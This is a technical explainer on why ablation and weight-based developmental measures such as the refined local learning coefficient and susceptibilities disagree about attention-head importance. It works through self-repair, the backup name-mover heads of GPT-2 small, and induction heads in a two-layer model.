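# Self-repair, redundant attention heads, and why ablation and developmental measures disagree

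## Two ways of deciding which attention heads matter

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, that carry information from one place in a text to another. Even a small model has more than a hundred of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which internal parts of a network produce which behaviour, usually decide whether a head matters by ablation: they disable the head and measure how much worse the model's output becomes. Ablation can understate a head's importance, because later parts of the model often change their own output and restore some of what was lost, an effect called self-repair. Developmental measures instead score a head by how tightly training has constrained its weights, usually at many points during training. The two approaches can disagree about the same head, and it is not obvious which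 to believe.

### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers either subtract the average logit first or report the difference between two logits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports the difference. It studies unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's on average, and it was the higher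 of the two 99.3% of the time.

The model turns tokens into logits through a stack of layers. It keeps one vector for each token position, the residual stream, which begins as a numerical code for the token and its place in the text. Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs read the stream, compute an output and add it back, so the stream's final state is the sum of the starting code and all the components' outputs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all.

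One set of a head's weights determines how strongly it attends from the current position to that position and each earlier one. A separate set determines what the head copies from those positions into the current position's stream. In the sentence about Mary and John, the heads that Wang and colleagues call name movers attend from the last word to "Mary" and add a vector that raises Mary's logit.

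Before the model computes its logits, a final LayerNorm rescales the stream: it centres the vector and divides it by a number σ proportional to the vector's length. A last matrix, the unembedding, then converts the result into logits. As long as σ stays fixed, the logit of any one token is a sum with one term per component, up to a constant:

logit = (w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ) / σ

Here cᵢ is the output of component i, and w is the direction in the stream that raises this token's logit. Crediting a head with "adding 2.0 to the correct logit" relies on this sum. But σ depends on the entire stream, so changing one head rescales the contribution of every other. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that σ tends to shrink when they ablate a head on the tokens where it contributes most. Every remaining term then grows, which restores part of the lost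 logit even though no other head or MLP has changed its output.

### Removing and replacing a head's output

Ablating a head means replacing its output, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, because later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues also found zero ablation noisy.

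Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. The average keeps what the reference inputs have in common and erases what varies among them, so the choice of reference set determines what the ablation removes. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over their original sentences, the replacement would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

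Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on a different input. A single substitute gives an erratic measurement, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew substitutes from 15 alternative prompts in *The Hydra Effect*. The experiments in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) use only mean and resample ablation, on the grounds that both keep the model closer to its normal internal states.

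Resample ablation is one case of activation patching, in which a researcher saves an internal value from a run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction matters. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted one is "The Louvre is in", copying a value from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the clean value was necessary for the answer "Rome". Copying from clean to corrupted tests whether that value is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. When two heads each supply the answer and either is enough, corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged, so the necessity test misses both heads while the sufficiency test finds them. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads, whose contribution grows when the main heads for a task are removed, in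 this way.

Patching a head's output changes what every later component reads. Path patching changes what one chosen receiver reads from the head and leaves the head's other connections unchanged. In the formalism of *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), patching a component is equivalent to patching all of its outgoing connections at once.

1. Run the model on the original input and on a new one, and save all internal values from both runs.
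2. Run the original input again with every head frozen at its original output, except the head under study, which gets its output from the new input.
3. Record what the receiver would compute in that situation.
4. Run the original input once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logits.

When the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the result measures how much the head affects the output without acting through any other head.

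### Direct effect, total effect and the difference between them

A head's direct effect is what its output contributes straight to the final logits, its own term in the sum above. McGrath and colleagues define it through an intervention: change the head's output, hold every other component at the value it had in the intact run, and record the change in the logit. With zero ablation the resulting drop equals the head's term exactly. With resample ablation it is nearly equal, since an output borrowed from an unrelated prompt seldom favours the right token. (Usage varies a little. The path patching of Wang and colleagues recomputes the MLPs along the way, so their direct effects include routes through MLPs, which McGrath and colleagues exclude.)

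The total effect is the full change in the logit when later components are free to respond. Ordinary ablation measures this quantity. If both effects count as losses from removing the head, then

total effect = direct effect − what later components restore

with any rescaling by the final LayerNorm included in the last term. Rushing and Nanda use the same bookkeeping when they define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect.

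The restored amount can be negative, meaning that ablating a head makes other heads do worse. For example, some heads in GPT-2 small steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and without them the name movers copy the wrong name. These heads have a large total effect but a small direct effect, because they don't write the answer themselves. A head with a small direct effect can therefore still be important. For reasons like this, McGrath and colleagues expected that ablation would generally show at least as large an effect as the direct measure, since it removes a component's own contribution and may also disrupt other components. But when they tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on prompts about facts, ablation showed a smaller effect than the direct measure for most prompts and layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its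 contribution, which they named the Hydra effect.

Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the correct logit and a later head, B, adds 0.3. When a researcher ablates A, B's input no longer contains A's output, and B's contribution rises to 1.7. This restores 1.4 of the missing 2.0, so the logit falls by only 0.6. A third head, C, has a direct effect of 0.8 and no backup, so ablating it lowers the logit by the full 0.8, more than ablating A does.

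| Head | Direct effect in the intact model | Loss from ablating it alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| B (backup for A) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ablation ranks C above A, although A contributes two and a half times as much to the answer. B ranks last, with a loss of 0.3, although it supplies 1.7 once A is gone. The separate losses for A and B add up to 0.9, but ablating both together produces a loss of 2.3 if nothing else responds. Patching in the opposite direction also underrates B. Its output in the clean run is worth 0.3, so copying that output into a corrupted run restores only 0.3. This sufficiency test works for two heads that are both active from the start, but B is mostly inactive until A fails.

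The same loss of 0.6 can also occur without any backup, if a later component subtracts 1.4 from the correct logit whenever A is active. Ablating A then removes both A's contribution of 2.0 and the subtraction of 1.4, so the logit again falls by 0.6. Such a component is a counterweight that already opposes A in the intact model, whereas B takes over only after A is ablated. The total effect of A is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to examine the later components individually to tell which one occurred.

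Self-repair can make ablation understate a head's importance, but how much this matters depends on the purpose. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit analysis, the search for the small set of components behind a behaviour, only requires sorting components into important and unimportant. Importance is very unevenly spread across heads, and repair is usually incomplete, so a strong head tends to stand out even when ablation understates it. Heads near the cut-off are easier to misclassify, because uneven repair can put them on the wrong side. Ablation is least reliable for backup heads. For the backup name movers of GPT-2 small, the scores in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) show that ablating heads one at a time identifies them little better than chance.

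There is also a conceptual problem that better rankings would not solve. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant if the rest of the model completely repairs its loss, or important but compensated for. Repeating the ablation cannot answer this, which is one reason to look for another kind of evidence.

### Scores taken from the weights

Developmental measures start from a head's weights. Training constrains some of these tightly, so that a small change to them spoils the model's predictions, and leaves others free to change without harm. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a minimal example in which the predictions depend only on the sum of two weights. One weight can rise while the other falls by the same amount without changing the predictions, so the data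 constrain only one of two directions. A developmental measure scores how tightly the data constrain a head's weights, or how the head responds when the data shift slightly. Researchers usually track the score across saved stages of training to see when the head takes shape. The local learning coefficient (LLC), for example, is roughly a count of the constrained directions. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) adapts the LLC to single heads and treats it as a measure of complexity, meaning how much information a head's weights hold. In the small model studied there, heads that followed simple rules tended to score lower than those that had memorised many word patterns.

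Complexity is different from causal importance, but there is a decent argument that the two should go together. Ji and colleagues reason that if more of the output depends on a head's weights, removing the head should change the predictions more, and displacing its weights should raise the model's error faster. Developmental scores would then be very convenient, because a researcher can compute them automatically for every component at every stage of training, without choosing whether to replace a head's output with zeros, an average or an output from another input. People still assemble circuits largely by hand, one task at a time. However, researchers still need interventions to learn which computation a head performs, because the scores do not show this.

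A developmental measure may flag a head even though ablating it changes almost nothing. The head may perform a function, as A does in the example, that self-repair hides from ablation. Alternatively, training may have constrained the head's weights even though the head does little, in which case its low ablation score is correct. Both methods may also miss a function that several heads share, because each method examines one head at a time while the heads that could compensate for it are still in place. A low score from both would therefore not prove that a head does nothing.

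## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues were the first to find backup heads. They were trying to identify every attention head that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentences about Mary and John, and they found the backups while checking whether they had missed any. Much of the later work on self-repair studies the same few heads.

### The task and the circuit

The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, because the missing name is the indirect object of the last verb. In the sample sentence, Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, using random names, places and objects and putting the first two names in either order. The score is the indirect object's logit minus the subject's, and its average of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. A head can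 increase the score by raising Mary's logit or lowering John's.

One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues describe follows roughly these steps. Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has occurred before, S-inhibition heads pass this information on, and name movers copy the remaining name. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9. Layers and heads are both numbered from zero, so the last of the 12 layers is layer 11.

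The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. At the last word of the sentence, their attention probability on the indirect object averages 0.59. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues took the model's internal representation of a name and passed it through the weights that determine what a head writes, as if the head attended only to that name. For each of the three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

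The S-inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They attend from the last word to the second "John" and write a signal that turns the name movers' attention away from him. The signal carries two pieces of information, which name is repeated and where its first occurrence stands. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, and found that a simple sum fits the results well:

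logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one. Name is 0 when the signal refers to an unrelated name. With both signals inverted, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model favoured John almost as strongly as it had favoured Mary.

Two further heads, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the right answer. These negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, which here is mostly Mary. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction and so limits the loss when the model is wrong. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, but the one active negative mover there attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the subject's logit instead.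 That helps with the task, and the head had the largest direct effect of any head.

### Removing the three name movers

The circuit has several copies of most kinds of head, so Wang and colleagues suspected it had more name movers than the three they had found, and they tested this.

1. They mean-ablated 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, averaging over the sentences with three unrelated names.
2. They measured the logit difference again. It had fallen by only 5%, to roughly 3.4.
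3. They repeated the path patching from every head to the logits, this time in the damaged model, and compared the direct effects with those in the intact model.

After the knockout, heads that had slightly favoured the right name became the main contributors to the logit difference. The negative name movers weakened, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise the logit difference. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains these heads as pushing down names that earlier heads have already promoted, which would account for some weakening. The change of sign in 10.7 is more surprising. If 10.7 writes against the names it attends to, the change would mean that it now pushed John down more than Mary.

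So the drop is only 5% because some heads contribute more and others subtract less. Backup heads therefore account for only part of the recovery, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how much.

There is also little reason to rely on the exact percentage. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the knockout in 2026, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%. The intact model's score was a full point lower than in the original experiment, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. In both experiments, most of the logit difference survived. In the rerun, the backup heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. As a group, they therefore already favoured the right name before the knockout, although the total does not show how the 0.57 was divided among them.

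### The eight backups

Wang and colleagues selected eight heads as backup name movers. Each had a direct effect of more than 2% after the knockout and belonged to no other group in the circuit. The second criterion excluded some S-inhibition heads that also contributed directly to the right answer after the knockout. They call the choice arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

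The heads fall into four groups according to what they did before the knockout. The table's third column follows from the order of the layers. The last column comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues kept only the circuit's 26 heads active and removed heads from that set in turn.

| Backup heads | Behaviour before the knockout | Removed name movers whose output they can read | Fall in logit difference when removed in turn |
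|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | None | 0.04 |
| 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Like name movers | 9.6 and 9.9 | 0.12, 0.23, 0.23 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | 9.6 and 9.9 | 0.16 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | All three | 0.04 |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the subject and favours it | All three | 0.42 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second mention of the subject and writes negatively | None | 0.14 |

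The figures in the last column depend on which heads had already been removed. After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues removed most of the backups one after another, but they tested 9.0 and 11.9 with the negative heads removed as well. Even so, 11.2 stands out. In the intact model it favours John, which should lower the logit difference. Yet removing it late in the sequence lowers the difference more than removing any other backup does, so its output must have changed a good deal by then. A head's behaviour in the intact model can evidently be a poor guide to its behaviour once other heads are removed.

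The paper's main text describes head 9.7 as copying the subject, whereas the appendix describes it as writing negatively, so the head's role is not quite settled. The appendix's description better fits how the head was selected, because lowering John's logit raises the score.

On ordinary sentences, a smaller circuit without these eight backup heads or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short. But when Wang and colleagues removed the same class of heads from both the smaller circuit and the model, the model's performance held up much better than the circuit's. The smaller circuit therefore failed their completeness test, which requires a circuit to match the model under removals as well as in normal operation. The 26-head circuit did better when they removed whole classes or random sets of heads, but not in every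 case. A search for the most damaging combinations found sets whose removal left the circuit and model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, so the eight documented backups are unlikely to account for all of the model's backup behavior.

### Responding to a loss and working in parallel

"Backup" can describe two different situations. A later head may change its output because a name mover's output is missing from the residual stream it reads. Or a head may already have been doing the same work as the name movers and simply continue when they are removed. Rushing and Nanda describe the name movers as sitting in earlier layers than the backups, which fits the first situation. That ordering holds for backup heads 11.2 and 11.9, but not for 9.0.

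Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and the layer adds their outputs to it only afterwards, so nothing that 9.6 or 9.9 writes can reach 9.0 or 9.7. The third name mover, 10.0, is in a later layer. On any given sentence, 9.0 and 9.7 therefore produce exactly the same vectors whether or not the three name movers are ablated. Ablating 9.6 or 9.9 can affect the backups in layer 10, but ablating 10.0 cannot, because it is in the same layer as they are.

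If the output of 9.0 cannot change, its measured contribution still can, for reasons that lie elsewhere in the model.

- The final LayerNorm may rescale it. If removing the name movers makes σ 10% smaller, the direct contribution of 9.0 grows by about 11% although its output is the same.
- The direct effects that Wang and colleagues report include routes through MLPs. Those in layers 9 to 11 read the output of 9.0 together with the rest of the stream, and they are not linear, so the same vector can have a different effect on the logits when the rest of the stream has changed.
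- They selected the backups only after removing the three strongest heads. A head with a modest but steady contribution can enter such a list because its competitors have gone.

None of these involves head 9.0 taking over a job. The most natural reading is that it is a weak name mover working in parallel with the three strong ones, and the 0.04 in the table is consistent with this.

A parallel head also cannot explain why the logit difference fell so little. Suppose one head adds 2.0 to the difference and a parallel head adds 0.5. Removing the first lowers the difference by the full 2.0, because the second still adds only 0.5. Parallel redundancy hides a loss only when the measure is all-or-nothing, such as whether Mary still ranks above John. For the logit difference to recover, something later in the model must change. Apart from rescaling, the only candidates are the heads in layers 10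 and 11 and the MLPs.

*Copy Suppression* gives evidence from the model's weights about how the later backups respond. It combined the weights that determine what a name mover writes with those that determine where a later head attends, and applied the result to 141 names. When a name mover has copied a name, its output tends to keep the backup heads in layers 10 and 11 from attending to that name. Removing the name mover stops this suppression, so the backups attend to Mary more.

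An experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* supports the same division. It removed the name movers and held all eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding 9.0 and 9.7 fixed changes nothing, because their outputs are the same with or without the name movers. The loss must come from the other six, which is good evidence that at least some of them respond to the removal.

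### Reading the heads from their weights

A head that responds to a loss needs weights that can do the missing job, and one can look for those weights without removing anything. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduce a method called MAPS that works out what a head does from its weights alone. For each head it computes the matrix

M = E W U

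where E holds the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input, W is the head's weight matrix for turning what it attends to into output, and U is the unembedding. The entry for a pair of tokens estimates how strongly the head promotes the second token when it attends to the first. To score a head for name copying in the GPT-2 family, Elhelo and Geva count how often a name's highest-scoring token is the name itself. They say a head implements the operation if this happens for at least 15% of names.

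The method picks out heads that matter for copying. In GPT-2 xl, the largest GPT-2 model, removing 133 heads with name-copying weights reduced accuracy on a name-copying task from 76% to zero. Removing the same number of random heads reduced it to 65%.

In GPT-2 small, MAPS identified all three name movers as name copiers and both negative name movers as heads that suppress names. It also found 21 other name-copying heads, including six of the eight documented backups. It missed one backup name mover and one head that Elhelo and Geva call a backup negative mover. Their discussion does not give either head's number, but the second is probably 9.7, the only backup that Wang and colleagues describe as writing negatively. A head can lower the subject's logit without copying names, so it would not be surprising if MAPS did not list 9.7 as a copier. The other omission has no such obvious explanation.

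Six out of eight is decent evidence that most backups have the necessary ability built into their weights before any knockout. The evidence is limited, though, because Wang and colleagues did not class the other 15 name-copying heads as movers or backups. One of these, head 8.11, has weights that favour copying for 88% of names. It promoted the name only 23% of the time on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 92% of the time on a prompt with examples of names being repeated.

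The difference lies in where the head attends, and MAPS leaves out the weights that determine this. It can therefore identify heads able to copy a name, but not which of them will do so when the name movers are removed. It also cannot distinguish a parallel head from one that responds to their removal, since both may have the same copying weights.

### Why the model would have spare name movers

Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen internal values to zero at each step. Because any one part of the model may be unavailable at a given step, training should favor having other parts that can fill in. Wang and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. McGrath and colleagues later found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation, though it may still have strengthened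 the backups in GPT-2 small.

Another possibility, raised in a footnote to the same paper, is that the heads have different functions and overlap only on a narrow set of sentences. Training is unlikely to preserve two heads that are redundant on all text. Some evidence supports this. Most of the name movers, backups and negative name movers also affect next-token prediction on repeated sequences of random tokens, where there are no indirect objects. Elhelo and Geva found that each of the five main and negative name movers implements many operations besides its work on names. Merullo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 medium, many of the heads that copy names in IOI copy colour words in a different task. On this view, a backup head may be redundant only for IOI, and its weights could matter a good deal on other text.

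## The case that developmental measures find heads ablation understates

Ablating a backup head on a single task cannot show what the head may do on other text, but a score computed from its weights can reflect all the text the model was trained on. Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that studies how structure forms in neural networks during training, have developed several such scores. They argue that patterns in the training data shape the weights, and that the loss around the trained weights reflects this. If so, heads with different jobs should have different scores, and those scores should change differently during training.

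The Timaeus papers often use ablation and do not set out to correct it. This section therefore draws on their reported results to argue that their developmental measures find heads whose importance ablation understates.

### The room around the trained weights

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Training ends at weights with a low loss, but many nearby weights usually do almost as well. The LLC describes how quickly the volume of these nearby weights shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller.

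Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the trained model's by less than t. Then

LLC = −log₂ [ V(t/2) / V(t) ], in the limit as t approaches zero.

Suppose a and b are the distances of two weights from their trained values, and the extra loss is a² + b². The settings with extra loss below t form a disc of area πt. Halving t halves the area, so the LLC is 1. If only the sum of the two weights matters, as in the example from Ji and colleagues, the extra loss is (a + b)² and the settings with extra loss below t form a strip. Halving t divides the strip's width by only √2, so the LLC is ½. In these examples, each constrained direction adds ½ and a free direction adds nothing. A direction in which the loss rises more gently at first, as a⁴ does, adds only ¼.

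George Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one that found the name movers, interpret the LLC as the number of bits needed to narrow down the weights enough to halve the remaining extra loss. Their refined version (the rLLC) applies the same definition to part of a model. To score one head, they fix every other weight at its trained value and vary only the head's own. They can also compute the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code, so that the score reflects what the head's weights hold about patterns in code.

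### Estimating the score by sampling

A single head has thousands of weights, so nobody can measure the volume directly. George Wang and colleagues estimate the rLLC from random samples:

rLLC ≈ nβ × (average loss over the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights)

Each sample is an alternative setting v of the head's weights, drawn with probability proportional to

exp( −nβ·L(v) − (γ/2)·‖v − v\*‖² )

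Here v\* is the head's trained weights, and L(v) is the loss on n pieces of text when the head has weights v and the rest of the model is unchanged. The inverse temperature β appears only in the product nβ, and the larger this product is, the more rarely the samples include weights with a high loss. The last term keeps the samples near v\* by penalising distance from it, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

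If V(t) is proportional to t raised to the power of the LLC, the average extra loss of the samples is the LLC divided by nβ, ignoring the pull towards v\*. Multiplying that average by nβ therefore recovers the LLC. For a single weight with extra loss a², the average is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives the ½ found above. The study used nβ = 30, so an average rise of 0.1 in the loss would mean an rLLC of 3.

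Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, draws the samples. It resembles ordinary training with added noise.

1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of text, and move the head's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Pull the head's weights slightly back towards v\*, and add a little random noise.
4. Record the loss and return to step 2.

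George Wang and colleagues took 200 draws from each of four independent runs. They acknowledge that the justification for the estimate assumes the trained weights sit at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. They also cannot guarantee that the estimates are accurate, because nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. But they have some confidence that a head with a higher estimate than another also has a higher true rLLC.

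### Sixteen heads in a two-layer model

The model has two layers of eight attention heads each, no MLPs, and about 3 million weights. It was trained for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. A label such as 1:7 means head 7 of layer 1.

| Type | What the heads do | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Attend to the token just before the current one | 0:1, 0:4 |
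| Current-token | Attends almost entirely to the current token | 0:5 |
| Induction | Continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram | Help complete common token sequences, including ones with gaps, such as "prevent … from" | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 and 1:0 to 1:5 |

An induction head depends on a previous-token head. Suppose "Prior Art" occurs in a document and "Prior" appears again later. The previous-token head has already added to the residual stream at "Art" that "Prior" came before it. The induction head can then attend from the second "Prior" to "Art" and predict that "Art" comes next. Among the multigram heads, 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5 specialise in matching brackets and similar pairs, such as "neither" and "nor".

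George Wang and colleagues computed each head's rLLC throughout training, both on the training text and on code, and grouped the resulting curves with four clustering methods. In layer 1, all four methods separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. The split was less clean in layer 0, where clustering into two groups put the multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads. They chose the number of groups by eye, because the usual quality measures work poorly with only eight curves per layer. But similar groups appeared, with some exceptions, in three more models trained from different random starting points. They also say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing how the rLLCs developed over training.

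For each head, they searched 100,000 samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most when they mean-ablated the head, and counted the distinct multigrams among those tokens. Multigram heads with more distinct multigrams tended to have a higher final rLLC.

All this is good evidence that the rLLC tracks real differences between heads. It is weaker evidence about whether ablation understates any head's effect, because ablation supplied the multigram counts and much of the evidence for the head types. But the agreement doesn't rule out understatement, because a head's type depends on which tokens the model predicts worse when the head is ablated, not on how much worse. If self-repair cut a head's effect in half on every token, the head would keep the same label.

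George Wang and colleagues computed rLLCs using a one-layer transformer's predictions as the data, so the scores reflected only patterns simple enough for one layer to learn. The scores fell sharply for the multigram heads in layer 0, which suggested that these heads had changed roles and begun to support layer 1. Path patching later supported this interpretation. By the end of training, the bracket-matching head 1:5 relied on the layer 0 multigram heads for nested brackets, but hardly at all for simple ones. This is probably the best argument for using the rLLC alongside ablation, since the researchers used it to decide where to intervene.

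### How the rLLC compared with ablation

In an appendix, George Wang and colleagues compare the rLLC with zero, mean and resample ablation at many points in training, scoring each ablation by the rise in the model's loss. Ablation takes less computation than the rLLC. The three versions of ablation mostly produced curves of similar shape. Resample ablation distinguished the types of head most clearly, but the differences were small enough that the researchers used mean ablation elsewhere in the paper.

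At the end of training, resample ablation ranked the heads in very nearly the same order as the rLLC. The rankings should have differed more if ablation had badly understated several heads that the rLLC rated highly. However, self-repair has few places to occur in this model, because only the heads in layer 1 and the final LayerNorm can respond when a researcher removes a head from layer 0.

Where the approaches differed, neither was always better. Ablation showed more clearly that 0:0 behaved unlike the other multigram heads for much of training, when it spread its attention over the spaces in the text. The rLLC better indicated that this head would end up as an ordinary multigram head, and it also distinguished the current-token head 0:5 and the induction head 1:6 more clearly.

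### Induction heads 1:6 and 1:7

Head 1:6 is the closest known example of a head that a developmental measure identifies and ablation understates. Its final rLLC on the training text is almost identical to that of 1:7. However, the ablation score of 1:7 rises distinctly during the training stage when induction heads form, whereas the curve for 1:6 is harder to tell apart from those of the multigram heads, though its shape differs somewhat from theirs.

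Computing the rLLC on code separates the two heads. Code repeats names and syntax, so George Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would score higher on code than on the training text, and multigram heads lower. Both predictions held, and 1:6 scored well above 1:7. They concluded that 1:6 might specialise in the kinds of repetition common in code. To check, they ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For 1:6, these involved more punctuation and special characters, which fits their hypothesis. Ablation could therefore detect the specialisation, but they looked for it only after seeing the rLLC results.

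They also used ablation to find out when each head forms. The in-context learning score is the model's average loss at the 500th token of a text minus its average loss at the 50th. It falls as the model learns to use earlier tokens. When they ablated 1:7 throughout training, the fall in this score coincided with the peak in the code rLLC of 1:6. When they ablated 1:6, the fall came several thousand steps earlier and coincided with the peak for 1:7.

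Each head can evidently support in-context learning while the other is missing. This may explain why the ablation curve of 1:6 is less distinctive, since 1:7 could already continue many repeated sequences by the time 1:6 formed. Two of the four training runs produced only one induction head, so a model of this kind does not need two.

Self-repair by a later component cannot explain this, however, because both heads are in the last layer and there are no MLPs. Ablating 1:6 leaves the output of 1:7 unchanged, and the final LayerNorm can only rescale what remains. But parallel heads can mask each other's importance when ablation is scored by the change in loss, because the loss levels off once the model is confident.

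Suppose the right token has one competitor, the two start level, and each induction head adds 3 to the right token's logit.

| Active heads | Probability of the right token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| One | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.693 |

Removing either head alone raises the loss by about 0.05, but removing both raises it by 0.69. The real overlap between 1:6 and 1:7 is probably smaller, because they specialise in different kinds of text. The rLLC may not avoid this problem either, since a loss that has levelled off also responds less to small changes in the weights.

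This example is also limited evidence for other reasons. Head 1:6 is less distinct in the shape of its ablation curve over training, but removing it could still have a substantial effect. The final rankings also match closely, which suggests that ablation did not misjudge 1:6 by much in the end.

Not every measure taken from the weights identifies 1:6. George Wang and colleagues also computed the Hessian trace, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all of a head's weights. By this measure, 1:6 could plausibly belong with the multigram heads, while 1:7 stood apart because its peak came later. Ablation gave a similar grouping. The Hessian trace uses the curvature at a single point, whereas the rLLC uses the loss at many nearby points. The rLLC's advantage with 1:6 may come from that difference or from the greater noise in the Hessian trace, and not simply from using the weights. They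 computed the closely related Fisher trace only for the whole model, where it was even noisier.

### Susceptibilities

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how heads in the same two-layer model respond to a change in the data. If a small fraction h of the training text were replaced with legal documents, the loss would change slightly at every setting of the weights, so SGLD would tend to sample slightly different settings. The average rise in loss caused by moving one head's weights would also change. The head's susceptibility to legal text is the rate of that change as h increases from zero, divided by nβ. Because the rLLC is nβ times the average rise in loss, a susceptibility is, loosely, the rate at which the rLLC changes as the data shift.

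Researchers do not have to retrain the model or sample it again for each new source of text. Baker and colleagues prove that

susceptibility = −Cov(R, D)

where R is the rise in loss on the training text when only the head's weights move, and D is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the training text. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together across the sampled weights.

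The per-token version replaces the new source with a single token in a particular context. D is then the loss on that token minus the average loss. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over all tokens before they interpret the sign. If the result is negative, changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely. They take this to mean the head helps predict the token, which they call expression. If the result is positive, such changes tend to make the token more likely, which they call suppression.

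They computed these values for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately to find the main ways the heads' responses vary together. All the heads shared the largest component, which accounted for 95% of the variance in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1. The second component separated the induction circuit (0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7) from the other heads. The induction circuit tended to express the continuation of repeated sequences and suppress word endings, while the other heads tended to do the opposite.

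Here 1:6 belongs with 1:7, and the analysis needed only the model at the end of training. The same division appeared in all four training runs, which makes it stronger evidence for the developmental approach than a single set of curves would be. The component accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.4% in layer 1, although it changed little when Baker and colleagues drew new samples of tokens. Head 1:6 also behaved partly like the multigram heads. On patent documents, its values for repeated sequences shifted towards suppression, though less than theirs did. A head that specialises in code might well behave this way on patents.

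Baker and colleagues also checked whether susceptibilities merely repeat what ablation measures. They compared each token's susceptibility with its change in loss under zero ablation, for heads 0:0 and 1:2 on code and on mathematics problems, and found negligible correlations. In a legal text, the susceptibilities of head 1:4 showed the repeated sequences, while the ablation results did not.

Susceptibilities clearly contain different information from ablation scores. But the lack of correlation between the two doesn't establish that susceptibilities capture contributions that ablation understates, because an unrelated quantity would also show none. The correlations shown cover two of the sixteen heads, neither of them in the induction circuit. They also rely on zero ablation, the version that was noisy in GPT-2 small.

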